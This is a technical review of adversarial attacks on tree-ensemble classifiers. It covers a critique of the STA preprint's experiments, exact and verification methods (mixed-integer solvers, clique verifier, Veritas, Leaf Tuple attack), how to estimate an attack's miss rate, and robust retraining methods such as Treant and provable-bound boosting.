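Castiglione and colleagues motivate STA with testing jobs that involve hundreds of trees, thousands of features and millions of inputs, for which they consider exact methods impractical. However, they tested no job of that size. Their forests had at most 1,500 splits each, compared with up to 819,000 in those that Rajhans and Khawarev attacked. The slowest run of STA-Exhaustive took 3.21 seconds, so the sampled version was unnecessary in this experiment. Sampling may make previously unmanageable tests possible, as the abstract claims, but the preprint contains no evidence that it does.

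The shallow forests were also poor models. The German Credit forest barely did better than approving every applicant, and the Adult forest's accuracy was 77.59% on a dataset where about 76% of people earn \$50,000 or less. Few organisations would deploy either one. The XGBoost models are more realistic, and STA had its worst result on one of them.

Large budgets make it hard to tell the attacks apart. In 9 of the 18 combinations, all four directed attacks left less than 1% accuracy. At a budget of 0.5 on the Breast Cancer forest, for example, all four left 0.17%. This is about one input in 569, the number of records in a widely used version of the dataset, so the attacks probably differed on at most one tumour. Smaller budgets would make adversarial examples rarer and a better search easier to distinguish.

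Three folds give only a rough idea of how much the results vary. On German Credit, the standard deviations at the two wider budgets are between 6 and 14 points, often larger than the differences between attacks. The 17-point gap holds for the tested models, since GenAttack fooled them on more inputs than STA did, but another XGBoost model trained on different applicants might show a gap of 5 points or 30.

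The experiment also doesn't compare STA with any attack designed for trees. Kantchelian and colleagues published an exact attack and a faster approximate one in 2015. The preprint cites their work but runs neither attack, even though an exact solver is most likely to finish on small forests. It doesn't cite the tree-specific attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. Without an exact answer, the table ranks the attacks but can't show how many model failures they all missed. The 7.07% left on the Adult forest could be people whose predictions no allowed change can alter, or people for whom such a change exists but every search missed it.

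The conclusion refers to experiments in "four application domains", but the results cover three datasets. The fourth domain may have been cut from an earlier draft.

### Later work

The preprint's public record lists one version, from 31 March 2022, and no journal or conference publication. There appears to be no peer-reviewed version, released code, replication or later paper that tests STA, although a less visible source, such as a thesis or company report, could include a test.

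Later work by other researchers includes *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024), which proposes ways to speed up attacks on trees and cites the exact and tree-specific methods that STA's experiment left out. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, whose literature search ended in March 2025, catalogues 61 attacks from 53 studies without citing STA. It doesn't cite Kantchelian and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues either, so STA's absence means little by itself.

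The lack of follow-up means that every accuracy and run time above comes from one team, using code that outsiders can't run, but it isn't evidence that STA fails. Anyone repeating the experiment has to correct the misprinted equations and guess the settings that the preprint leaves out. If the new figures differ from the published ones, it will be hard to tell whether the original results or the guesses were wrong.

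## Measuring what a search misses with tree-specific and exact methods

To find out whether the last 7.07% of people in STA's test of the Adult random forest are safe, a tester needs a method that can prove no adversarial example exists. The structure of trees makes such proofs possible and also allows searches that jump directly from one flat region to another.

### Upper and lower bounds

If an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of $\bar r$, the minimal adversarial perturbation $r^*$ can't be larger than $\bar r$. A verifier works from the other side. It proves that no adversarial example exists within some distance $\underline r$, so

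$$\underline r \le r^* \le \bar r$$

An exact solver closes the gap by finding $r^*$. For a fixed budget, an input is vulnerable if $\bar r$ is within the budget and robust if $\underline r$ is beyond it. Otherwise, its robustness is unknown. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. True accuracy at that budget lies between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

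In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used a label-only attack on a boosted ensemble that detects web spam. With features scaled from 0 to 1, the attack's average perturbation was 0.027, while the exact minimum averaged 0.00076. A tester relying on the attack would have overestimated the average safe distance 36-fold.

### The exact solver

Kantchelian and colleagues turn the search for the minimal perturbation into a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. General-purpose software such as Gurobi can solve it. The program has one variable for each distinct split and one for each leaf, so its size grows in proportion to the ensemble, but the time to solve it can grow much faster.

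For the two-tree example, there are three split variables, each equal to 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false:

- $p_1$ for $x_1 > 0$
- $p_2$ for $x_2 > 0$
- $p_3$ for $x_2 > 1$

Five leaf variables record which leaf is active in each tree. Tree A has $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_3$, with values of +1, −0.5 and −1, and Tree B has $l_4$ and $l_5$, with values of +0.6 and −0.2. For the input (0.3, 0.4), the program is

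$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise } & b \\
\text{subject to } & p_3 \le p_2 && \text{(splits agree)} \\
& l_1 + l_2 = p_1 = 1 - l_3 && \text{(root of Tree A)} \\
& l_1 \le p_2 \le 1 - l_2 && \text{(second split of Tree A)} \\
& l_4 = p_3 = 1 - l_5 && \text{(Tree B)} \\
& l_1 - 0.5\,l_2 - l_3 + 0.6\,l_4 - 0.2\,l_5 \le 0 && \text{(label changes)} \\
& 0.3\,(1 - p_1) \le b && \text{(change to } x_1) \\
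& 0.4\,(1 - p_2) + 0.6\,p_3 \le b && \text{(change to } x_2)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint rules out an $x_2$ that is above 1 but not above 0. The next three activate exactly one leaf per tree and make it match the splits. The last two measure how far each feature has to move. For example, $x_2$ doesn't have to move to stay between 0 and 1, but it has to move by 0.4 to reach 0 and by 0.6 to reach 1.

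The solver first lets every variable take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives $b = 0.077$. This is a valid lower bound, but only about a quarter of the true distance. The solver then tries each value of a split variable. With $p_1 = 0$, the minimum is 0.3, and a real input achieves it. With $p_1 = 1$, the fractional minimum is 0.213. This is below 0.3, so the branch could still contain a smaller distance, and the solver also splits on $p_2$. Setting $p_2 = 0$ gives 0.4, and setting $p_2 = 1$ makes a label change impossible. This proves that the minimum is 0.3 without trying every combination of leaves.

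Crossing some thresholds requires moving slightly past them, so Kantchelian and colleagues add a margin of 0.0001. Even this margin could matter on the web-spam model, where the average minimal distance is below 0.001.

The program can also include rules about valid inputs. For example, if several yes-or-no columns represent one category, one extra constraint makes exactly one of them "yes". The constants 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 can be any measure of the change needed to reach an interval, so a tester could replace them with percentile differences and use the same budget as STA.

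Running time is the main obstacle. Kantchelian and colleagues trained one ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6 to resist attacks, and the solver hadn't finished with it after a day on a six-core machine.

### Proving robustness with overlapping boxes

Chen and colleagues don't use a general-purpose solver. For a given budget, their verifier does the following:

1. Compute the bounding box of every leaf, and discard leaves that no allowed change can reach.
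2. Draw a graph with one node per remaining leaf, and connect two leaves if their boxes overlap.
3. Look for a set of leaves, one from each tree, that are all connected to each other. Such a set is called a clique.
4. Check whether any clique has a score with the opposite sign.

Every clique corresponds to a real region of the input space because of a special property of boxes. If every pair in a group of boxes overlaps, all of them share a common point. (Three circles can overlap in pairs without sharing one.)

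Checking every clique can still take exponential time, so the verifier computes a bound. For an input with a positive label, it adds up the lowest reachable leaf value in each tree, ignoring whether the leaves are compatible. If the total is positive, the input is safe.

This bound can be too pessimistic. Suppose an ensemble has one feature and two trees. Tree C gives −1 if $x > 0.2$ and +2 otherwise, and Tree D gives −1 if $x < -0.2$ and +2 otherwise. The input $x = 0$ scores 4. With a budget of 0.3, each tree can reach its −1 leaf, so the bound is −2 and the verifier can't rule out an attack. But no value of $x$ is both above 0.2 and below −0.2, so the true minimum is 1.

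The remedy is to merge trees into small groups and list the compatible combinations within each group. Merging Trees C and D removes the impossible pair and proves the input robust. Each further round of merging tightens the bound but takes more time, and merging all the trees gives the exact answer. A tester can stop after any round and still have a valid bound. Chen and colleagues turn the yes-or-no check into a distance by repeating it in a ten-step binary search.

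On nine boosted models with ordinary training, the verifier's average lower bound was 66% to 100% of the exact distance, and the verifier ran 3.4 to 3,163 times faster than the exact solver. On the HIGGS physics dataset, the verifier took 1.29 seconds per input, while the exact solver took 68 minutes. A version of the exact program that allows fractional values took nearly as long as the original on large models and gave a bound of only 13% to 31% of the exact distance.

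The comparison is less precise for the four slowest models, because the exact averages cover 50 inputs and the verifier's cover 500. For the ten-digit MNIST model, Chen and colleagues report an exact average of 0.011. Zhang and colleagues later got 0.014 for the same model, also averaging over 50 inputs. The verifier's bound of 0.011 equals the first figure and is 79% of the second.

With few features, the exact calculation takes polynomial time even for an ensemble, because the number of cliques then grows only polynomially with the number of leaves.

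### Veritas

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a method meant to fix two weaknesses of the merging method. Each round of merging takes much more computation than the last, so the verifier often stalls after a few rounds. It also gives no concrete adversarial example unless it finishes. Veritas builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time, always extending the most promising partial combination.

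To find the lowest score within the budget, Veritas estimates the minimum score for each partial combination of leaves. It sums the values of the leaves chosen so far, then adds the lowest value from each remaining tree, counting only leaves that overlap all the chosen ones. This estimate is never higher than the true minimum for that combination, so the lowest estimate among the unfinished combinations is always a valid lower bound.

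With Trees C and D and a budget of 0.3, choosing Tree C's −1 leaf restricts $x$ to values above 0.2. Tree D's only compatible leaf is then +2, so the estimate is 1. Choosing Tree C's +2 leaf leaves Tree D's −1 leaf available, so the estimate is again 1. Both estimates are positive, so Veritas has proved the input robust without choosing a leaf in Tree D.

Veritas can also reduce the weight of the second part so that the search favours nearly complete combinations. It then finds real inputs sooner, though not always the best ones. The search therefore gives both upper and lower bounds, which get closer the longer it runs.

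Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the merging method on an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5 per digit. Each calculation was limited to 10 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory. Across 12,600 calculations, Veritas always gave a tighter bound on the score. The tighter bounds improved the final distance in only 15.5% of the binary searches, since a better bound often leads to the same yes-or-no answer. Veritas proved its distance optimal in 99% of cases, and whole-number pixel values made this easier. In a separate test with random constraints, larger ensembles and deeper trees left wider gaps.

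### The Leaf Tuple attack

A verifier proves safety, but testing is mostly a search for failures. The Leaf Tuple attack by Zhang and colleagues uses the same boxes to find close adversarial examples quickly. It represents each input by its leaf tuple, which lists the leaf the input reaches in each tree, and searches over tuples instead of individual inputs.

The attack starts from an adversarial example and moves closer to the original input:

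1. Find the current tuple's region, where the boxes of all its leaves overlap, and the point in it nearest to the original input.
2. Identify the trees whose boxes have an edge at that point. Only these trees stop the point from moving closer.
3. For each of them, keep all the other trees' leaves fixed and list the leaves that this tree could switch to.
4. Discard any switch that restores the original label.
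5. Make the switch that brings the region closest to the original input. Stop if none brings it closer.

Step 3 finds only possible combinations of leaves, because each new leaf must overlap the region that the other trees define. Only one leaf changes, so step 4 can update the score quickly by subtracting the old leaf's value and adding the new leaf's value.

In the two-tree example, HopSkipJump could get stuck at (0.3, 0), at a distance of 0.4 from the input (0.3, 0.4). The leaves there are −0.5 in Tree A and −0.2 in Tree B, and only Tree A has an edge at that point. Switching Tree A to its +1 leaf would restore the positive label, but switching to its −1 leaf keeps the label negative. The nearest point in the new region is (0, 0.4), at a distance of 0.3, so the leaf-switching attack crosses the corner and reaches the minimum in one step.

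The search can still get stuck. Suppose two adversarial regions lie in the same direction with a safe region between them, and the safe region's two edges come from different trees. Moving from the far region to the near one requires changing two leaves at once, because changing only one restores the original label. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by using 20 random starting points and trying up to 300 random changes whenever the search stops. They also let trees that share a threshold change leaves together. Trees often share thresholds when feature values are whole numbers.

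A wider search would find closer examples but take longer. On MNIST, a search that could switch to any leaf of any tree, and then moved the input to fit, gave an average Euclidean perturbation of 0.081 in 2.37 seconds. The Leaf Tuple attack, without random changes, gave 0.108 in 0.105 seconds. On average, it examined 368 tuples per step and took 159 steps.

### How close the attacks come

Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with HopSkipJump, SignOPT, Cube and a region-based attack. Cube moves a few randomly chosen features at a time to the edge of the budget and keeps the changes that weaken the correct label. The region-based attack searches only regions that contain training examples from another class, so it needs the training data as well as the model.

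These are the average largest changes to any feature, for ordinarily trained boosted models and features that run from 0 to 1. The second column is the lower bound from Chen and colleagues' verifier:

| Data | Lower bound | Exact | Leaf Tuple | Cube | HopSkipJump | SignOPT | Region-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.220 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.256 | 0.258 | 0.247 |
| Diabetes | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 0.113 |
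| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.143 | 0.277 | 0.480 | 0.963 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.195 | 0.983 |
| Forest cover | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.047 | 0.086 |
| HIGGS | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.099 |

On the ten-digit model, which has 200 trees per class, the Leaf Tuple attack's average was 2.07 times the exact one and took 0.237 seconds per image, compared with 375 seconds for the exact solver. Cube's average was 4 times the exact distance and SignOPT's 13.93 times, on either side of HopSkipJump's 8.36. Cube and SignOPT took about 4 seconds each. (HopSkipJump's time is unclear, because the introduction gives 1.8 seconds and the results table gives 28.7, with a note that it fluctuated.)

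The ratio of 2.07 is uncertain because the attack's average covers 500 images and the exact solver's covers only 50. With Chen and colleagues' exact average of 0.011, the ratio would be 2.6. The exact solver's small sample doesn't affect the ranking of the attacks, because all five ran on far more than 50 images.

The region-based attack did well on breast cancer but was useless on MNIST, where its average change was nearly a pixel's whole range. Cube was the worst attack on breast cancer and the second best on the four larger datasets in the table. The Leaf Tuple attack had the lowest average change in every row. On random forests, with 100 test inputs per dataset, its average was at most 17% above the exact method's average.

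These averages also don't show how many failures an attack misses at a given budget. An attack that finds distances twice the minimum on every input still misses no failures if the budget is larger than all of those distances.

Kantchelian and colleagues also propose a faster, approximate attack that changes one feature at a time. At each step, it calculates how every possible change to a single feature would affect the score, then makes the best change. Each step visits each tree node roughly once and considers thresholds at any distance from the current feature values. But the attack minimises the number of changed features and doesn't limit how far each one moves, so a tester has to restrict each feature to the interval the budget allows.

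### Reusing what earlier attacks found

Testing thousands of inputs on the same model repeats much of the work. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* uses the fact that adversarial examples for one model tend to change the same few features. In 10,000 attacks on each of two models, fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples.

The method records which features change in the first few hundred attacks and keeps the ones that change most often. For each later input, it fixes all the other features at that input's values and removes the branches that can no longer be reached. It then runs Veritas or the exact solver on this pruned ensemble. Any adversarial example it finds also works on the original model, but if it finds none, one may still exist that changes a fixed feature. A mixed version therefore runs the full search whenever the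 pruned search finds nothing.

Across ten datasets and three kinds of ensemble, the pruned search was 9 times faster than the full search on average, and up to 36 times faster. The mixed version was 4 times faster on average. For 7.5% of inputs on average, and 17.1% in the worst case, the pruned search reported no adversarial example although the full search found one.

These percentages understate the problem because they leave out searches that timed out. In that worst case, a random forest on vehicle data attacked with Veritas, the pruned search succeeded on only 67.3% of the inputs that the full search could attack. The mixed version avoids these misses, so it can measure accuracy under attack without changing the result. But it overstates the minimal perturbation, since the pruned search may return an example that is further away. On an XGBoost model for MNIST, the average distance rose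 from 0.006 with the full exact solver to 0.020 with the mixed version.

The budgets were also large. For this MNIST model the budget was 0.3, about 50 times the average minimal distance, and nearly every image had an adversarial example within it. With a budget close to the minimum, a search that holds most features fixed would probably miss more adversarial examples.

The same paper compares the full Veritas search with the Leaf Tuple attack on four XGBoost models. Veritas was 25 to 60 times faster, with the same success rate. But the Leaf Tuple attack searches for the closest adversarial example, which is harder than finding any example within the budget, and an equal success rate means little when almost every input is easy to attack. The distance Veritas returns in this mode doesn't measure robustness, because Veritas searches for the most confident wrong answer. On MNIST, its average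 change was 0.289, just inside the budget.

Research on verifying trees has continued. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* cites 2024 work that extends robustness verification to models with more than two classes, and *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) cites a conference paper by Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues on sensitivity verification, a related problem.

### Comparison with smoothing

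All the methods in this table use the splits and leaf values of the original model, so anyone who can run STA can also run the others:

| Method | Distance or budget | What a result proves | Evidence on scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| STA | Any interval for each feature | Successes are real after a check on the original model; failures prove nothing | Tested on 100 trees of depth 4 |
| Leaf Tuple | Sum of changes, Euclidean distance or largest change | An upper bound | 0.24 seconds per image with 200 trees per class |
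| Clique verifier | Any interval for each feature | A lower bound | 5 to 9 seconds per image on the same model |
| Veritas | Any interval for each feature, plus validity rules | Bounds on both sides, or an exact answer if it finishes | 10,000 searches in 5 seconds to 19 minutes with 50 boosted trees |
| Exact solver | The Leaf Tuple measures, or the number of changed features, plus validity rules | The exact minimum if it finishes | 375 seconds per image with 200 trees per class |

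STA's percentile budget gives each feature an interval, and together these intervals form a box. The clique verifier and Veritas both accept a box as input, so they can check STA's results at the same budget.

STA estimates the effect of crossing a threshold from the gradient of the smoothed trees, while the tree-specific methods calculate it and need no temperature. Smoothing may still be useful for very large batches, because a graphics processor can follow the gradient for many inputs at once. It may also help with validity rules that are hard to write as linear constraints, such as a rule about the ratio of debt to income. Published run times don't show which approach is faster, because the STA preprint doesn't specify what its times cover.

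Computing exact results for STA's experiment was probably feasible. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* reports that the exact solver took an average of 0.08 seconds per input on an XGBoost model with 50 trees of depth 4 and 103 features. STA's models had similar trees, and German Credit has only 1,000 applicants. Even at several seconds per applicant, the whole dataset would take a few hours.

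### Estimating the miss rate

If Veritas or the exact solver is fast enough, a tester can run it on every input and use its answer directly. If not, a random sample is enough to estimate how many failures the attack missed:

1. Run the attack on the whole test set, and confirm every success on the original model.
2. Take the inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, and draw a random sample of about 100. The other correctly classified inputs are already known to be vulnerable.
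3. Run the Leaf Tuple attack on the sample with the same budget and validity rules. Any success is a missed failure.
4. Run Veritas or the clique verifier on the rest, and then the exact solver on any that remain unresolved. Set a time limit for each input.
5. Count the missed failures, the inputs proved robust and the inputs still unresolved.

These checks don't need the minimal distance. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) points out that fixing the budget turns the optimisation problem into a yes-or-no question, which may be much easier to answer.

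Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs, of which the model classifies 900 correctly. The attack succeeds on 500, so accuracy under attack is 40%. The tester checks 100 of the 400 survivors and finds 30 missed failures, 65 robust inputs and 5 that are unresolved. Scaled up to all 400, the attack missed about 120 failures, or 140 if the unresolved inputs are also vulnerable. True accuracy at this budget is then about 26% to 28%, not 40%. The miss rate is

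$$\frac{\text{missed}}{\text{found} + \text{missed}} = \frac{120}{500 + 120} \approx 19\%$$

or 22% with the unresolved inputs. The denominator should contain only vulnerable inputs. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 12% to 14% and make the attack look better.

Sampling adds further uncertainty. With 30 failures in a sample of 100 from 400 inputs, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, or roughly 30 of the 400 inputs. Even if the sample contains no failures, the attack may still have missed some. In that case, the hypergeometric distribution, which covers sampling without replacement, gives an upper limit of 10 missed failures among the 400, with 95% confidence. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* uses this distribution for a similar test.

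The tester shouldn't replace unresolved inputs with easier ones, because the inputs that take longest to check may also be the hardest to attack. The miss rate applies only to the model, budget and attack settings tested. Measuring it on a smaller ensemble that the solver can handle may reveal a faulty attack, but it can't show that the attack works as well on the full model.

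## Retraining a vulnerable ensemble and testing it again

When a test finds too many failures, the model's owner can train a new ensemble to resist small changes to the input. One way is to add adversarial examples to the training data. Another is to change the training algorithm so that it accounts for possible perturbations when it places each split.

### What makes an ensemble robust

An ensemble's robustness depends on how far inputs lie from the splits that affect their label, and on how many trees' outputs a small change to an input can alter at once.

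Take six training points with one feature. The points at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 are negative, and those at 0.64, 0.68 and 0.9 are positive. An ordinary algorithm splits at 0.62, which separates the two classes perfectly. With a budget of 0.1, a split at 0.4 is safer:

| Split | Correct without an attack | Correct under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.4 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

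Three points lie within 0.1 of the first threshold, so an attacker can push all three across it. The second threshold misclassifies the point at 0.6, but no point lies within 0.1 of that threshold.

Sometimes the safer split is just as accurate. More than 80% of the pixels in the MNIST images of handwritten digits are exactly 0 or 1, and any threshold between those values separates them equally well. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, plotted the thresholds of models trained on these images. The ordinary model often split very close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change can move a pixel across the threshold. Their robust model, trained for a budget of 0.3, almost always split between 0.3 and 0.7.

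The number of trees whose outputs change together matters because the label depends on the sum of those outputs. Suppose three trees each give +1 above a threshold and −1 otherwise. If all three split at 0.61, moving an input from 0.68 to 0.58 changes the score from 3 to −3. If they split at 0.11, 0.36 and 0.61, the same move changes only one tree's output, and the score stays positive at 1.

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary boosted models were much less robust than models trained for robustness, whatever their depth or number of trees, so using shallower trees doesn't replace retraining.

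### Adding adversarial examples to the training data

The simplest approach is to attack the training inputs, add the changed versions with their correct labels, and train again. In the six-point example, the attacker can move 0.6 to 0.7, 0.64 to 0.54 and 0.68 to 0.58. With these three points added, the split at 0.62 classifies 6 of 9 points correctly and the split at 0.4 classifies 7 of 9, so an ordinary training algorithm now chooses the safer split at 0.4 over the one at 0.62.

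Kantchelian and colleagues attacked the current ensemble at every boosting round and added the resulting examples to the training data. According to Chen and colleagues, this made the model more robust to changes in a few features but less robust under the other three distance measures. They suggest that the cause is the vulnerable trees from the first rounds, which stay in the ensemble even though later trees learn from the new examples.

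Rajhans and Khawarev instead retrained the whole model. They used Square Attack, the random search that keeps improvements, to create adversarial examples at a budget of 0.3 standard deviations, and added enough of them to enlarge the training set by 25%. On the phishing data, XGBoost's Robustness Index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.001. On UNSW-NB15, the index rose from 0.184 to 0.340 for the random forest and by 0.075 for XGBoost.

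The phishing forest got worse after retraining, with its index falling from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarev think the training budget was too large for a model that was already moderately robust, and suggest tuning the budget. The evidence for a real decline is weak, though, because each retraining result comes from a single run. The paper's main results also give the same forest's starting index as 0.793, a difference of 0.024, which is about half the reported fall.

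XGBoost's gain on phishing is far too large to explain this way, but it may not make the model safer in practice. Square Attack probably relied on impossible values between the valid feature values, and retraining may only have moved thresholds towards the middle of those gaps, as in the robust MNIST model. That would explain why ordinary accuracy barely changed, but the new thresholds would protect mostly against inputs that can't exist. Retraining with only valid examples would test this explanation.

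The average can also hide failures at the largest budget. The retrained UNSW-NB15 forest was 32% accurate at a budget of 0.167 but only 7% accurate at 0.3, the budget used to create its training examples.

#### Training on examples from a smoothed model

A tester can train a tree ensemble with FGSM or PGD examples by running either attack on a smoothed copy and adding the confirmed results to the training data. Rajhans and Khawarev state that tree ensembles don't allow this training because the models aren't differentiable, which is true of the original model but not of the smoothed copy.

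Kantchelian and colleagues, Andriushchenko and Hein, Calzavara and colleagues, and Rajhans and Khawarev all used other attacks in their training experiments, so their results don't show whether smoothed-gradient examples would work better. Smoothed-gradient examples are attractive mainly because generating them is fast, which would let a developer attack the model again after each round of training. But a gradient search that rarely changes yes-or-no columns would also produce few training examples that protect those columns.

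### Choosing splits by their worst-case score

A training algorithm can also consider the attacker when it chooses each split. Chen and colleagues replace the ordinary split score $S$ with the lowest score that an attacker can cause:

$$j^*, v^* = \arg\max_{j,\,v}\; \min_{\mathcal{I}'}\; S(j, v, \mathcal{I}')$$

Here $\mathcal{I}'$ is any version of the node's training set in which each example has moved by at most $\epsilon$. Only examples within $\epsilon$ of the threshold can change sides.

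In the six-point example, the split at 0.62 has an information gain of 1 bit, the maximum. If an attack moves the three nearby points across the split, each side has equal numbers of positive and negative points, and the gain drops to 0. The split at 0.4 has a gain of 0.46 bits with or without the attack, so the robust algorithm chooses it.

Trying every combination of moves would take exponential time, so for boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four cases: the points near the split all stay put, all go left, all go right, or all swap sides. The algorithm then uses the lowest of the four scores.

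On the five datasets where the exact solver could measure the boosted models, robust training increased the average minimal perturbation by a factor of 1.2 to 4.9. Accuracy hardly changed on three, but fell from 96.5% to 88.0% on cod-rna and from 98.0% to 95.9% on another. Three of the robust models had deeper trees, which Chen and colleagues say were sometimes necessary to keep accuracy comparable.

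The measured improvement depended on the attack. For distinguishing 2s from 6s, retraining raised the exact average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.064 to 0.315, almost fivefold. The distances measured with a label-only attack were too large, at 0.168 before retraining and 0.406 after, and showed only a 2.4-fold increase.

#### Treant

Calzavara and colleagues point out that this method's four cases can miss the worst attack, and that a later split can give the attacker a better option than the one the algorithm accounted for.

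Treant, their alternative, sorts the training examples at each possible split into three groups: those that always go left ($\mathcal{L}$), those that always go right ($\mathcal{R}$), and those whose side the attacker can choose ($\mathcal{U}$). It then finds the leaf values $a$ and $b$ that minimise the loss under attack:

$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{L}} \ell(a, y_i) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{R}} \ell(b, y_i) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{U}} \max\{\ell(a, y_i),\, \ell(b, y_i)\}$$

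For common losses, this function is convex, so a numerical solver can find the minimum without listing every combination of moves.

To deal with later splits, Treant adds constraints. In an example from the paper, seven training points have target values of −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the attacker can push the third point from the left side of the first split to the right. The loss is the sum of squared errors:

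| Tree | Leaf values, left to right | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | −1, 2 | 5 |
| Robust split | −1.5, 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Second split on the right, no constraint | −1.5, 1, 2 | 3.75 |
| Second split on the right, with the constraint | −1.5, 1.5, 2 | 3 |

After the robust split, the attacker does best by pushing the third point to the right, where its error is 1.6. The unconstrained second split reduces that error to 1, so the attacker leaves the point on the left, where its error is 1.5. The second split therefore makes the tree slightly worse under attack. The constraint keeps the error on the right at 1.5 or more, so the attacker gains nothing by leaving the point on the left instead.

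Calzavara and colleagues compared a forest of Treant trees with Chen and colleagues' method and with adversarial boosting, the approach that adds new examples at every round. They attacked all the models exhaustively, using permitted edits with costs and a total budget. These are the areas under the ROC curve at the largest budget for each dataset, where 0.5 corresponds to random guessing and 1 is perfect:

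| Data | Adversarial boosting | Chen and colleagues' method | Treant forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Wine quality | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Credit default | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Malware | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Part of Treant's lead may come from the type of ensemble. Its trees formed a random forest, while the adversarial boosting code used a boosting library. In the same paper, ordinary forests usually withstood attacks better than ordinary boosted models. The edit rules also favor Treant, which trains against them directly, over Chen and colleagues' method, which assumes a fixed range for each feature.

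On the wine data, the Treant forest made almost no use of residual sugar and volatile acidity, which the attacker could alter and both rival models relied on. Avoiding alterable features is another way to keep a small change from affecting the outputs of many trees. Treant took about three times as long to train as Chen and colleagues' method on the wine data, and nearly the same time on the credit data.

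### Minimising a provable bound on the error

Andriushchenko and Hein train boosted trees with the simplest of the verifiers' bounds, which adds up the worst reachable leaf in each tree:

$$\tilde{G}(\mathbf{x}, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|T|} \min_{\|\boldsymbol\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\, f_t(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol\delta)$$

Here $f_t$ is the weighted output of tree $t$, and $y$ is +1 or −1. Each new tree $f$ tries to minimise

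$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\Big(\tilde{G}(\mathbf{x}_i, y_i) + \min_{\|\boldsymbol\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y_i\, f(\mathbf{x}_i + \boldsymbol\delta)\Big)$$

where the loss $L$ falls as its argument rises. The algorithm grows the tree greedily and then prunes any branches that raise the total bound. This pruning addresses the problem of later splits that Treant handles with constraints. Every tree added to the ensemble is guaranteed to lower the bound on the training loss.

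The paper's main comparison uses the exact solver to find the robust test error, which is the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies either immediately or after some allowed change. Weak attacks therefore can't distort the results. Each cell below gives the ordinary test error followed by the robust test error, in percent, for boosted trees of depth 4:

| Data and budget | Ordinary | Trained on adversarial examples | Chen and colleagues' method | Provable bound |
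|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.0 / 27.0 | 0.7 / 13.1 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7 / 55.2 | 26.6 / 46.8 | 22.1 / 40.3 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 3.4 / 37.6 | 10.9 / 24.8 | 10.2 / 24.2 | 6.9 / 21.3 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6, 0.3 | 0.4 / 89.6 | 2.3 / 15.1 | 0.5 / 6.9 | 0.7 / 3.8 |
| Road signs, 100 km/h against roadworks, 8/255 | 0.9 / 6.0 | 1.0 / 8.4 | 1.5 / 9.7 | 2.6 / 4.7 |

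The provable method had the lowest robust error on all eight datasets. On the road-sign dataset, the other two methods made the model less robust than ordinary training did, so a developer can't assume that a hardening method has worked. The provable method also reduced accuracy, particularly on the diabetes dataset, where ordinary error rose by 4.6 points. Most of the datasets are image tasks, and the method assumes continuous features, so the results provide little evidence about credit data with many categorical features.

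Training models to minimise the bound also made the bound more accurate. It overstated the robust error by up to 10.4 points for ordinary models but by at most 0.5 points for models trained this way, so a tester can often skip the exact solver. However, this training is slower. In the worst case, its time grows with the square of the number of examples $n$, compared with $n \log n$ for XGBoost.

### Ensembles built to be cheap to verify

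A developer can remove the bound's remaining error by keeping the thresholds of different trees far enough apart. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) defines large-spread ensembles, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. A change within the budget can then cross a feature's thresholds in at most one tree, and verification takes polynomial time. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted models, which add scores instead of counting votes.

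When the budget limits each feature separately, an attacker can then push every tree to its worst reachable leaf at once, because no two trees require moving the same feature in different directions. The sum $\tilde{G}$ is therefore exact. Trees C and D, for which the bound was too pessimistic, don't meet this condition, because their thresholds are 0.4 apart and a budget of 0.3 requires a gap of more than 0.6.

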